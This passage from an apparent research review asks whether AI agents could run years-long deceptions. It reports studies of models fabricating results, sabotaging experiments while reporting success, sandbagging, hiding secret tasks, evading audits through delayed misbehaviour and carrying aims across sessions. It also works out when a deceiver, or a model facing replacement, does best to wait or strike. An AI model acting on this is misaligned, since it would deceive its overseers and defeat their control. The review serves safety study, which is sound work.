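Random events, such as conflicting goals, orders from above or missing information, put the performer under pressure. At the lowest of four pressure levels, it might learn that part of a survey was missing. At the highest, it might learn that all the original research was gone, which gave it a much stronger reason to make up results.

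After the project ended, a third model, the auditor, read the whole trajectory and marked each interaction as deceptive or not. It also rated the severity of each deception from 0 to 4. Xu and colleagues ran each of 11 models 20 times, with the same events for every model.

| Model | Interactions marked deceptive | Average severity of those interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 2.46 |
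| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8% | 1.89 |
| Grok 4 | 29.7% | 1.96 |
| o4-mini | 31.3% | 2.44 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.5% | 2.52 |
| o3 | 41.4% | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.3% | 2.51 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 2.72 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65.2% | 2.69 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.1% | 2.51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.3% | 2.80 |

Most of the deception consisted of made-up information. Claude Sonnet 4 deceived least often, but its deceptions were more serious on average than Gemini's. All these models came out between November 2024 and August 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

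Xu and colleagues studied how pressure affects deception in two models, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o. Both deceived more as the pressure rose from low to high. But GPT-4o deceived less at the highest level, and its transcripts show that it often responded to the most alarming events by reminding itself to be honest and reliable.

The models that deceived most also had the lowest trust scores, with DeepSeek V3 averaging below -0.75. Xu and colleagues conclude that deception erodes trust, but a weaker model may do worse work, which would both lower the supervisor's trust and give the model more failures to hide. In either case, these models were bad at deceiving. A successful long con would combine serious deception with high trust, as when Garbo deceived the Germans and they still awarded him the Iron Cross.

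#### A chain of deception

In some runs the performer drifted from its instructions and, unless the supervisor corrected it, eventually made things up. Xu and colleagues call this a "chain of deception." In one example, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to "specify the round ID" when citing documents. Gemini kept omitting it, then claimed to have "internalized the requirements for sentence-level traceability" while still citing incorrectly.

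The claim was false, but a model that cannot follow a citation rule may also be unable to tell when it is breaking the rule. Even if Gemini lied deliberately, it was covering up a failure that had already happened. Jia Tan's useful patches to xz, by contrast, prepared for an attack more than two years later. The performer in LH-Deception only had to satisfy the supervisor and would have gained nothing by betraying it at the end, so it had no betrayal to prepare for.

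Most of the deception was also visible almost immediately. The auditor found 7.1 percent more deceptive instances when it read the whole trajectory than when it judged only the step right after each event. Up to 12.6 percent of these additional instances involved omissions or false statements that came several turns later. Taken literally, these figures imply fewer than one delayed deception for every hundred instances that the narrower audit caught.

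The supervisor was a model, and a human manager might have been harder or easier to fool. The auditor was also a model, although Xu and colleagues had people check its reliability. The researchers also argue that short tests miss deception that appears in long ones, noting that GPT-4o's deception rate was only 29.3 percent on a static test called DeceptionBench. That comparison is weak because the two tests use different tasks and scoring.

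Later tests cover the same kind of behavior. *DecepEval* (2026) includes long workflows in which an agent must report its progress and correct errors. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) measures how often an agent lies to a simulated customer over repeated rounds and how the customer's trust changes.

### Continuation tests

In a continuation test, researchers give a model a history in which an AI has already begun to sabotage its work, then see whether the model carries on. The test doesn't measure whether the model would start the deception itself. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes such a test of four Claude models, which played research agents inside AI companies.

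AISI first gave the models complete research tasks with no sabotage in the history, using 297 scenarios. None of the models sabotaged the research. For the continuation test, AISI had a separate model produce realistic records of sabotage, cut them off at various points and let the tested models take over.

Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 percent of runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none. In the small share of runs where Mythos Preview continued sabotage that the earlier reasoning had discussed, it presented its work as harmless 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know what caused the difference.

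Continuation tests measure whether a model accepts a plan from an earlier session, as an agent running a long con would have to do repeatedly. They provide much weaker evidence about whether it would start such a plan, and AISI says the relationship between the two is still unclear.

Models can sometimes tell that the history is not their own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models detect inserted or edited text more often than chance. A model that notices the change might stop for that reason alone. Järviniemi and colleagues' replays of the July 2026 incident have the same weakness.

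Models can also recognize the test. When AISI asked them to, all four reliably distinguished its scenarios from real use. An earlier AISI study, *Investigating models for misalignment*, helps explain how. The models could not reliably tell real work from the same kind of work in AISI's simulated environment, but they could still recognize the safety scenarios, so the tasks revealed the test more than the setting did. A patient deceiver would sabotage research only when confident of success, and AISI acknowledges that a sophisticated model might do this and that its method might not catch it.

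#### Two months of work in one session

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gave models a longer invented past. The agent's instructions said it had worked on a research project for two months and had become the team's informal technical lead. Old messages showed that it had objected to the next experiment and that the project lead had overruled it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced essential data with zeros and reported that everything had gone well. It admitted this only when the project lead asked direct questions before the release. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of its 20 runs, and ten other models never did in 200 runs.

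The scenario tests how a model uses trust but not whether it can earn it, because the model only read about its two months of good work in a single session. The researchers had also searched for situations in which models would misbehave, and Gemini said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Gemini also confessed, and a model that tells the truth when someone asks the right question is unlikely to keep up a deception for years.

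### Secret-keeping tests

A misaligned agent would have to hide its aim from developers who can read its reasoning, the text it writes while working out what to do. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes several tests of whether Claude Mythos Preview could keep a secret.

The SHADE-Arena test gives a model an ordinary task and a secret second task to complete without being detected. Earlier models almost never succeeded when they wrote out their reasoning at length. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time. On a similar test that Anthropic considers closer to its own internal use, Mythos Preview did about as well as earlier Claude Opus models.

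In another test, the model is told never to reveal a password, and an AI investigator tries to extract it over a long conversation. No recent Claude model reliably kept the password secret. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6, mainly because the investigator could more easily trick it by writing the start of its reply for it.

The password test is closer to the building phase of a long con than SHADE-Arena is, because the model only has to keep something hidden, without also acting covertly. But the building phase lasts much longer than one conversation. If an agent had a 95 percent chance of keeping its secret in each session, and someone checked every session, it would have about an 8 percent chance of keeping the secret through 50 sessions (0.95^50).

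#### Choosing when to act

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos Preview could pick a good moment to act, by telling it to attempt the secret task only when confident of avoiding detection. With the most effective instructions, the model attempted just one of the SHADE-Arena tasks and succeeded in about 35 percent of its attempts. On the other test, the same instructions made the model attempt fewer tasks but lowered its success rate on those it attempted. Anthropic concluded that the model could not reliably identify good opportunities.

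A deceiver could also misbehave so rarely that an audit would probably miss it. Anthropic tested whether models can control their behavior this way by asking them to perform a harmless action at a specific low rate. Some managed it when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness, but in more realistic settings all of them stopped performing the action. Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessors because it tended to second-guess itself whenever its own method indicated that it should act.

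These results may underestimate what a model with an aim of its own could do. The prompt contained the secret, which may have made the model more likely to mention it. A misaligned model might also do badly on purpose. Anthropic thought this unlikely, but it found one transcript from a different test in which Mythos Preview chose a lower-scoring answer to look less suspicious.

Training may also have affected the results. Because of a technical error, the software that scored Mythos Preview during training had access to the model's private reasoning in about 8 percent of episodes. This could have taught the model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning, but Anthropic does not know whether it did.

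### Hidden-goal audits

In a hidden-goal audit, one group trains a model to have a secret aim or habit, and another group tries to discover it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an early audit of this kind on a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden aim.

Human teams cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. After questioning a model, the investigator made ten guesses about its hidden behavior and passed if any was right.

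With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of its audits. Its best tool, which used another model to write varied text for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0 percent. But success depended heavily on how the target had learned its behavior. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest, which had learned from examples of the behavior and then received the stronger training against confessing.

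In one of the behaviors, the model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this through ordinary questioning, but did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how the model treated people from different companies. The investigator found the behavior in 15 of 16 audits of one such model and 14 of 16 of another.

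Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on models that its researchers had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and did not flag two harmless models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so they were easier to detect than a careful deceiver would be.

#### The model that waited

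A more recent audit tested something closer to a long con. Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The model behaved well until then, and the audit did not detect the trained behavior.

Anthropic explained that an audit may miss behavior that rarely or never occurs in the situations it covers. The model had not learned to hide its habit or avoid mentioning it, and Anthropic's separate monitoring of model activity caught the flaws. The model was trained to delay, so the exercise is not evidence that a model would choose to wait. But a delay of only a few sessions got it through an audit that had caught the misaligned models in every earlier exercise.

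### Tests across sessions

The agents that reused each other's notes in the July 2026 incident all had the same task. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder case, in which the later agent has a different task and no harmful aim in its instructions.

In the first session, the researchers gave an agent a harmful or unwanted aim that it could not yet carry out. In the second, another agent started unrelated work with access to the first agent's saved notes. The researchers counted a run only if the first agent recorded the aim and the second acted on it. This happened in 58 percent of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the aim, in 18 percent when they described only values that might lead to it, and in none when they were normal.

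Das and colleagues tested how long the aims lasted in ten combinations of a model and a scenario, with up to 100 unrelated sessions in between. In eight of the ten, the notes grew substantially, and in five of those eight the aim remained almost as effective after 100 sessions as at the start. It faded in the three most harmful scenarios. In one of these, an agent in a later session decided that the note was malicious and left a warning for other agents.

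The agents were much worse at waiting for the right moment. They attempted the harmful action in 72 percent of runs where the opportunity existed, but also in 32 percent of runs where it was impossible or unsuitable. A long con would be very unlikely to succeed with so many premature attempts.

The overall rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Das and colleagues used an automated search to find instructions that produced the behavior. The second agent was also following a note rather than a plan of its own. Still, the results weaken the argument that an AI agent could not sustain a long con because it forgets everything between sessions.

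### Games that reward a good reputation

In a long con, the deceiver must give up something now to be trusted later. The economist Joel Sobel showed in 1985 that a person who deals repeatedly with someone may be more honest to build credibility. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) tested a language model with a related two-round game.

In each round, an agent tells a user how confident it is of completing a task. The user either pays the agent a fee to do it or does it herself. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails, but the user sees the result and may not hire it again. If she does the task herself, she learns nothing about how the agent would have performed.

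Suppose the agent has a 20 percent chance of completing the first job. If it bluffs, it collects the first fee regardless, but gets the second job only if it completes the first. If it admits its doubts, it gives up the first fee but is guaranteed the second job. If both jobs pay the same, bluffing earns an average of 1.2 fees and honesty earns one. But if the second job pays three times as much, bluffing earns an average of 1.6 times the first fee and honesty earns 3 times the first fee, so even an agent that cares only about money does better by being honest early.

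Arghal and colleagues proved that complete honesty is never an equilibrium (a stable combination of strategies) in their game. If the user expected complete honesty, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent could bluff without seeming dishonest.

The researchers told the language model which tasks it would probably fail, and it still claimed high confidence on 56 percent of them. It bluffed less when the later fee mattered more, so it gave some weight to its reputation, even when that reputation was secure enough for it to bluff safely. The game contains a small version of the trade-off behind a long con, but the second round offers only another fee, not the much larger gain that would justify years of good behavior.

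*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used longer games. Groups of five AI agents played ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do and then acted. In one game, diners split the bill equally, which tempts each of them to order an expensive meal.

The agents often planned to break their word. In the games where they did so most, their private plans already described more than 90 percent of the broken promises. This is evidence of planning within a round, although a written plan may not reflect how a model reached its decision. Some of the broken promises were harmless. Llama 4 Maverick usually announced an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which left the group better off.

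Over the ten rounds, deception mostly stayed level or fell. In the dining game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke its word every time in the first round but only 6 percent of the time in the second. When all the agents in a group used the same model, deception increased in only one case, that of GPT-5.2 in a game where someone had to volunteer to take a loss. Its rate of deception rose from 10 percent to more than 30 percent as other agents showed they were willing to take the loss.

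A long con would instead show almost no deception for several rounds and then a sudden betrayal. The absence of this pattern is not very reassuring, because the payoffs were the same in every round, so a late betrayal offered no larger reward than an early one.

### The gap between these tests and a long con

These tests separately measure abilities that a long con would require an agent to combine. The agents in Das and colleagues' study preserved an aim for 100 sessions but did not have to win anyone's trust. In LH-Deception, the supervisor's trust in the performer could grow, but the performer had no secret aim. A model could do well on each test and still fail to combine the abilities. It could also do badly on a test because it had no reason to be patient.

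None of the test designs involves real targets or has a model run several false identities, as MI5 did for Garbo's network. The Mythos 5 agent that attacked a software maintainer did deal with real people and invent supporters, but only for a few days and because a test had gone wrong.

Long tests also risk being out of date by the time they finish. Researchers published their investigation of Mythos 5's behavior three months after the incident, and Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by then. A test that lasted 28 months, as Jia Tan's deception did, would produce results about a model that few people still used. Researchers can shorten the wait by inventing a past for the model, as Lynch and colleagues did, but they then can't learn whether the model could have earned the trust that this past gives it.

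| Design | Duration | Planning | Several identities | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LH-Deception | 14 linked tasks | Little, since most lies hide failures | No | No |
| Continuation tests | An invented past | Only whether a model continues a plan | No | No |
| Secret-keeping tests | One task or conversation | Partly, when the model chooses its moment | No | No |
| Hidden-goal audits | Usually short | No, since training supplies the behavior | No | Only as auditors |
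| Memory tests | Up to 100 sessions | Partly, when an agent saves an aim for later | No | No |
| Repeated games | Two to ten rounds | Yes, but mostly within a round | No | No |

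## What the cases share, and whether an AI agent could sustain such a deception

Current tests measure the skills needed for a long con one at a time, so the best evidence of how those skills work together still comes from real deceptions.

| Case | Duration | Who supplied credibility | Feedback channel | What the target wanted to believe | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Maoist party | About two decades | A real teacher and some sincere members | Chinese briefings and money | Western communists were siding with Beijing | A former officer revealed it in 2004 |
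| Operation Trust | About six years | Real monarchists and tsarist generals | Exiles' letters and meetings | The Soviet state would fall at little cost | A senior member fled and exposed it |
| Double-Cross System | About five years | Spies whom Germany had chosen | Decrypted German messages | Germany had good spies in Britain | Germany lost the war |
| Englandspiel | About two years | Captured agents with real radios and codes | New agents and supplies from London | A Dutch resistance network was ready | Prisoners escaped, and the Germans later closed it |
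| Crypto AG | 48 years of secret ownership | The founder's reputation and unwitting staff | The NSA's success in reading messages | Their machines were secure | The CIA gave it up in 2018, and the press revealed it in 2020 |
| ANOM | About three years | Criminals who recommended it | Users' own messages | They had found a safe phone | Police ended it to make arrests |
| xz Utils | 29 months | Jia Tan's useful patches | The maintainer's replies | A capable helper had arrived | An engineer noticed slow logins |
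| Iranian journalists | About 15 months | Invented authors with polished articles | Editors' decisions | They had found willing writers | OpenAI exposed it |
| Agent in a Fedora account | About seven weeks | An established contributor's account | Maintainers' replies | Someone was fixing bugs | Another contributor raised the alarm |
| Romance-baiting experiment | Seven days | The agent's own conversation | Volunteers' replies | They were making a friend | The researchers told them |
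| Mythos 5 test | Under four days | Invented supporters | Replies on GitHub | Nothing in particular | A stranger found the malware, and the run hit its text limit |

The two longest deceptions, the Dutch party and Crypto AG, mainly collected information. They could run for decades without getting anyone to act on a false report. No operation in the table that needed this lasted much longer than six years. With so few cases, the pattern could be chance, and a war determined how long two of them lasted. But the pattern makes sense, because someone who only listens gives the target fewer false statements to discover.

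Most of the long deceptions also gained credibility from people or institutions the target already trusted. The main exception is Jia Tan, who earned trust through work that anyone could inspect. This route is probably the most open to an AI agent, which can produce useful work with little effort but has no trusted person or institution to vouch for it.

An agent would usually have less evidence of whether its target believed the deception than the intelligence services had. The British could read what German officers told each other, whereas an agent that deals with someone online sees only that person's replies, and a suspicious person can write misleading ones. An agent with access to its target's email or internal documents would be much better informed.

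### Why a hostile adviser tells the truth

Economists have studied when an enemy gains by being honest. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a decision maker who must rely on an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the decision maker wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Either can claim to be a friend, so only the adviser's conduct is evidence of the adviser's motives.

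In each round, the adviser learns something useful and reports to the decision maker, who acts on the report and then finds out whether it was true. The adviser may be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who chooses whether to lie. A lie brings the enemy an immediate gain but ends all future influence, while the truth preserves that influence for a later round, when more may be at stake. An enemy therefore has reason to tell the truth until the stakes are high enough to justify a lie, which Sobel describes as cashing in on a reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarize the usual result of such models as early trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust.

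*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives an example in which a board fills a post in each of five rounds. A dull candidate always provides half a unit of value. A more capable one provides a full unit if he follows the policy the board wants and nothing if he follows the opposite policy. The board thinks the chance that he shares its aims is only one in three, so it would choose the dull candidate if there were only one round.

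Over five rounds, the board does better by hiring the capable candidate at the start. If he secretly opposes the board, he follows its policy for three rounds, has a 50 percent chance of following it in the fourth, and pursues his own policy in the fifth. With Salonen and Wiberg's payoffs, this earns him 10 units on average, compared with 7 if he shows his real aims in the first round.

The board learns nothing from the first three rounds because a loyal candidate would have behaved the same way. It learns something only from a good fourth round, and even that raises the chance that the candidate is loyal only from one-third to one-half.

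The board's choice is still reasonable, because it receives an average of about 4.2 units over the five rounds, while the dull candidate would have provided 2.5. A target can therefore suspect a source and still be right to use it, as long as a betrayal would do limited harm. In this example, a betrayed board loses one round of service, whereas dozens of people died because SOE trusted its Dutch radio operators.

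#### When lies do not end the relationship

Sobel's decision maker discovers each lie soon after acting on it, but the Germans never worked out that Garbo had deceived them. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes a later version of the model, by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque, in which the adviser's information is imperfect. A false report may then be an honest mistake, so an enemy can sometimes lie and keep its position. This version is closer to Garbo's case, and it may also suit AI, because language models make many honest mistakes, which would give a deceptive one a ready excuse.

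Other economists have added a penalty for lying itself to their models, as Arghal and colleagues note in their review of this research. Training an AI to be honest might have a similar effect, since it would then need a larger gain to make a lie worthwhile. But the AI would still have an incentive to wait for a large gain.

Suspicion can also spoil honest advice. In Morris's model, an adviser who shares the decision maker's aims may lie because the truth would make her look biased. If she cares enough about being believed later, her advice conveys no information. A company that replaced any AI agent whose advice resembled a hostile agent's could have the same problem, because it would be selecting for agents that avoided unwelcome truths.

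*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, applies similar reasoning to an AI adviser. It describes a hypothetical politician whose AI falsely warns that a longtime human adviser is working against them. Many of the AI's earlier warnings were also surprising but proved correct, so this one does not stand out. A think tank's report and many letters seem to confirm it, but they come from the same AI. A politician who checked every claim would work more slowly than rivals who did not.

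The post presents an argument but no experiment, and it assumes AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely. But the false confirmation it describes has a precedent in the Trust, whose material reached foreign intelligence services through sources that seemed separate.

### When waiting pays

To take a much simpler example than Sobel's model, suppose a deceiver can seize a prize today or wait a year. If it waits, the prize grows by a factor *g*, but there is a chance *d* that someone exposes the deceiver first and it gets nothing. Waiting multiplies the prize by *g*(1 − *d*) on average, so the deceiver does better on average by waiting if this number is greater than 1.

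- If the prize doubles each year (*g* = 2) and the yearly chance of exposure is 20 percent (*d* = 0.2), the product is 1.6, so the deceiver should wait.
- If the prize grows by only 20 percent a year (*g* = 1.2) and the risk is the same, the product is 0.96, so the deceiver should strike now.

In the first case, a deceiver that planned to wait five years would have a 33 percent chance of getting that far (0.8 to the power of 5). But the prize would be 32 times as large, so the plan would be worth about 10.5 times the original prize on average. A deceiver that cared only about the average would accept being caught two times out of three, while one that strongly preferred a surer gain would strike earlier.

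If *g* and *d* never changed, the deceiver in the first case would wait forever. In practice, the prize eventually stops growing. Once Jia Tan could publish releases of xz, there was little more authority to gain in that project. The risk can also jump, as it did when another developer proposed a change that would have defeated the xz attack.

The example leaves out what the deceiver gains while waiting. Crypto AG's owners received intelligence every year, so they had little reason ever to strike. The example also leaves out punishment, which would make waiting less attractive to a deceiver that could escape punishment by acting early.

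Governments face the same choice with their secret advantages. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, points out that using a double agent or a broken code to surprise an opponent usually risks revealing it, so a government must decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important. He concludes that leaders may be overconfident in predicting their opponents just when the stakes become high. Their confidence may rest on how the opponent acted when little was at stake, which is when a patient deceiver would have behaved well.

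### How secrets leak as more people share them

The chance of exposure depends partly on how many people know the secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of this to show that popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, would require too many people to keep quiet. For a group whose size stays constant, the model has two parts:

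φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*φ)

Here *N* is the number of people who know, *p* is the chance that any one of them gives the secret away in a year, and φ is the chance that at least one does. *L* is the chance that the secret comes out within *t* years. The model covers accidents as well as deliberate leaks, but it leaves out discovery by outsiders.

Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, misleading forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left men with syphilis untreated. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 agency staff over six years, which gives a *p* of about 4 in a million. For the FBI he counted 500 people over six years, which gives about 245 in a million, 60 times as high.

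To keep the risk of a leak below 5 percent for ten years, a group could have up to 1,257 members with the lower value of *p*, but only about 20 with the higher one. For the Dutch Maoist party, where about 25 agents kept the secret for 35 years, the model gives a risk of a leak of 0.4 percent with the lower value and 19 percent with the higher one. The party's long secrecy is unsurprising either way, so small deceptions like it tell us little about which value is right.

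#### Errors in the formula

Grimes's original formula was wrong for groups whose size changes. It showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling as conspirators died. Robbins (2017) explains in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that this is impossible because nobody can make an exposed conspiracy secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (March 2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time. The results for groups of constant size did not change.

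The formula for constant groups is also inaccurate for very large groups, because it uses φ, a probability that cannot exceed 1, as the average number of leaks per year. Even if everyone on Earth knew the secret, its calculated chance of surviving the first year would be 37 percent. This is why Grimes's estimates for his largest conspiracies are all slightly above three years, although some involve far more people than others. For an organization of a few hundred people, the error is negligible.

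#### What the critics say

The formula's inputs are a bigger problem. Robbins points out that perhaps only hundreds or tens of people knew about PRISM. If 300 people knew, *p* would be about 100 times as high. Grimes chose large numbers to be generous to the conspirators.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only exposed conspiracies, which could make leaks look more common than they are. Nobody can correct for this by counting the conspiracies that stayed secret. Grimes acknowledged the possible bias but thought his generous head counts outweighed it. That may well be true, but three scandals are too few to establish it.

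Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith's argument that the people who exposed these scandals were not conspirators. Edward Snowden, who revealed PRISM, had discovered the program and objected to it. The relevant number may therefore be how many people are in a position to find out, which is very hard to estimate. At Crypto AG, those people would have included engineers who knew nothing about the CIA.

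Crypto AG also contradicts the model's assumption that one leak is enough, because the company survived several accusations from former employees. Hagen argues more generally that confessions often fail to convince people, and that a conspiracy may need secrecy only until it achieves its aim.

The model also assumes that the risk stays constant if the number of people does. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which restates the model with the corrected formula, calls the process "memoryless." In real organizations, the risk changes with events such as an arrest or a dismissal. Grimes's work supports the conclusion that a secret is safer when fewer people know it, but it cannot be used to predict how long a particular deception will last.

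### Would copies of one model keep a secret better?

An AI agent could do work that would otherwise require people who knew the secret. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, argues that secret weapons programs would no longer need human workers who might blow the whistle. In Grimes's model, replacing those workers with AI would reduce the number of people who know the secret.

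But the AI could give the secret away itself, as Claude models did in Anthropic's password test. The models' record of keeping secrets looks far worse than Grimes's estimates for people, though most National Security Agency employees never face such determined questioning.

Grimes also assumes that people leak independently. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are more likely to fail in the same way. If 100 copies each have a 1 percent chance of revealing a secret and behave independently, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one reveals it. If they all behave identically, that chance falls to 1 percent, but if one copy reveals the secret, all 100 do.

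Real copies probably fall between these extremes. In Lynch and colleagues' scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the experiment in only about half of its runs, while Mythos 5 kept attacking in every replay where the UK institute gave it only facts about the victim.

People and copies also have different reasons to talk. A copy has no career to protect and no grudge over a lost job, like the one held by Crypto AG's salesman Hans Bühler. But its developer can question it thousands of times, and it won't remember the previous attempts. A question that makes one copy confess will probably work on others. An organization staffed by copies might therefore keep its secret longer than one staffed by people, but the whole secret might then come out at once.

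### Can an agent work for long enough?

Jia Tan's deception lasted more than two years, whereas evaluators usually use hours to describe how much work an agent can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

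The gap is wider than it looks, because a long con needs to succeed more reliably than half the time. A deception with 100 steps and a 1 percent chance of a fatal mistake at each would have only a 37 percent chance of success (0.99 to the power of 100). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99 percent horizon accurately would require many more tasks, all of them very short. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring.

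But much of a long con's building phase consists of short, separate jobs with long waits between them. Garbo's 315 letters took MI5 years to send, yet a current model could write any one of them in minutes. A deception can also survive some mistakes, as the Germans' patience with their agents showed. An AI agent mainly needs to remember what it has said and what it is trying to achieve, which a time horizon does not directly measure.

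Capability is also growing quickly. METR estimated the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and found in November 2026 that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a person's working year, in about 22 more months. The trend may not last, and METR's tasks mostly involve software, so an agent that can do a year's programming may still be poor at choosing when to betray someone.

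#### Replacement by newer models

Developers replace their models much faster than intelligence services replace their officers. Anthropic was testing Mythos Preview by April 2026, the UK institute was testing Mythos 5 in July, and Mythos 5.1 was out by October. At that pace, a deception as long as Jia Tan's would span about nine models.

This is a small problem for people who use AI to deceive, because the plan stays with them, as it did with the BVD's officers. They can give each new model the same instructions and records, or keep running an old model if they have their own copy of it.

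A misaligned model is in a different position because its successor may not share its aim. In the waiting example, suppose there is also a chance *r* each year that the developer replaces the model before it acts. Waiting is then the better choice only if *g*(1 − *d*)(1 − *r*) is greater than 1. With *g* = 2 and *d* = 0.2, the model does better to attack now if *r* is above 37.5 percent. Frequent replacement could therefore prevent a long con but encourage an earlier attack, before the model had gained much trust.

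A misaligned model would also have to deceive several parties at once, including its developer and the people it worked with. *Le Bureau des Légendes* (Galiani and Mettola La Giglia, 2026) models a person forced to serve two rival intelligence agencies. In the model, the arrangement always collapses eventually, and its expected duration falls exponentially as the number of rival agencies grows. Part of the collapse is due to the model's fixed final date, and an AI agent might not face the same coercion. Still, each party that watches the agent has its own chance to notice something wrong.

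#### Passing on an aim

An agent could use saved notes to pass on its aims to the agent that replaces it. In Das and colleagues' tests, saved notes preserved some aims for 100 sessions. But a developer can read or delete the notes, and a later agent may reject them.

Forethought describes a more durable method, which it calls secret loyalties. An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else, as a human spy does. Forethought is most worried about the head of an AI company, who could replace the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation would then do the same to the next, until secretly loyal systems were running parts of the government and the military.

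In this scenario, replacing models would help the deception. Each new model would be more capable than the last and would acquire the aim through training, with no incriminating note to find. A misaligned model that helped train its successor might pass on its aim in the same way, although Forethought's argument is mainly about loyalty to a person.

In April 2025, Forethought believed it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because models' deception was basic and easy to discover, and the training involved a lot of technical work. It expected the task to become much easier once AI systems did most AI research with little human oversight, though it acknowledged that detection methods would improve too.

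Anthropic has trained a model whose delayed misbehavior got past an audit, so some of what such a deception requires now exists. But that is not evidence that a model would secretly train its successor to wait before misbehaving. The argument for secret loyalties is therefore a stronger warning about people who control an AI company than about a model acting for itself.

#### Money and legal identity

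An agent needs money for computing, and perhaps for wages and rent. It could earn this money or, like several honeypot organizations, get it from its targets. But the CIA and the BND had to buy Crypto AG before they could make any money from it. An agent that started with nothing would probably have to choose a cheaper deception.

A legal identity is harder to get, because someone has to be legally responsible for a company, its bank account and its taxes. Unwitting employees might fill some of these roles, but one of them might ask who is really in charge.

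An agent could probably already help sustain a long con if people supplied the money, the names and the difficult decisions. No misaligned agent in the AI cases came close to obtaining all of this by itself.

### The sceptical case

A sceptic can point out that states ran six of the eight deceptions in the table that lasted more than a year, and that nobody has established who was behind xz. The states supplied much more than patience and good writing. The Soviet secret police controlled the border that visitors crossed and could arrest anyone who learned too much. MI5 had ministries to decide which true information was safe to send. The FBI could run a criminal phone network without fear of prosecution. An AI agent has none of these powers, and a more capable model would not automatically gain them.

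This argument is strong against an AI version of the Trust but weaker against an AI version of Jia Tan, who needed only an email address, programming skill and time. Even if a state was paying, the deception did not depend on the powers of a state.

The record is also selective. Historians write about the Trust and Garbo because they were remarkable, while a false organization that failed in its first month would have left little trace. If such failures were common, the famous successes make long deceptions look much easier than they are. Deceptions that nobody has discovered are also missing from the record, which biases it in the opposite direction. There is no good way to tell which bias is larger, so the cases show that long deceptions are possible but not how often they succeed.

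No AI agent in the table kept up a deception for years. The longest-running agent, in the Fedora case, lasted about seven weeks, and people ran the longer Iranian campaign.

However, the lack of a longer case is weak evidence because there has hardly been time for one. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. If an agent had begun a deception that month and followed Jia Tan's timetable, it would not plant its backdoor until July 2027, and its public record until then would consist of useful patches.

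Tests give the sceptic better evidence, since they do not depend on anyone discovering a real deception. Das and colleagues and Anthropic both found that models could lie but were bad at judging when to cash in, in Sobel's terms. A deceiver gains little from waiting if it then acts at a random moment.

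## What could detect a patient deception

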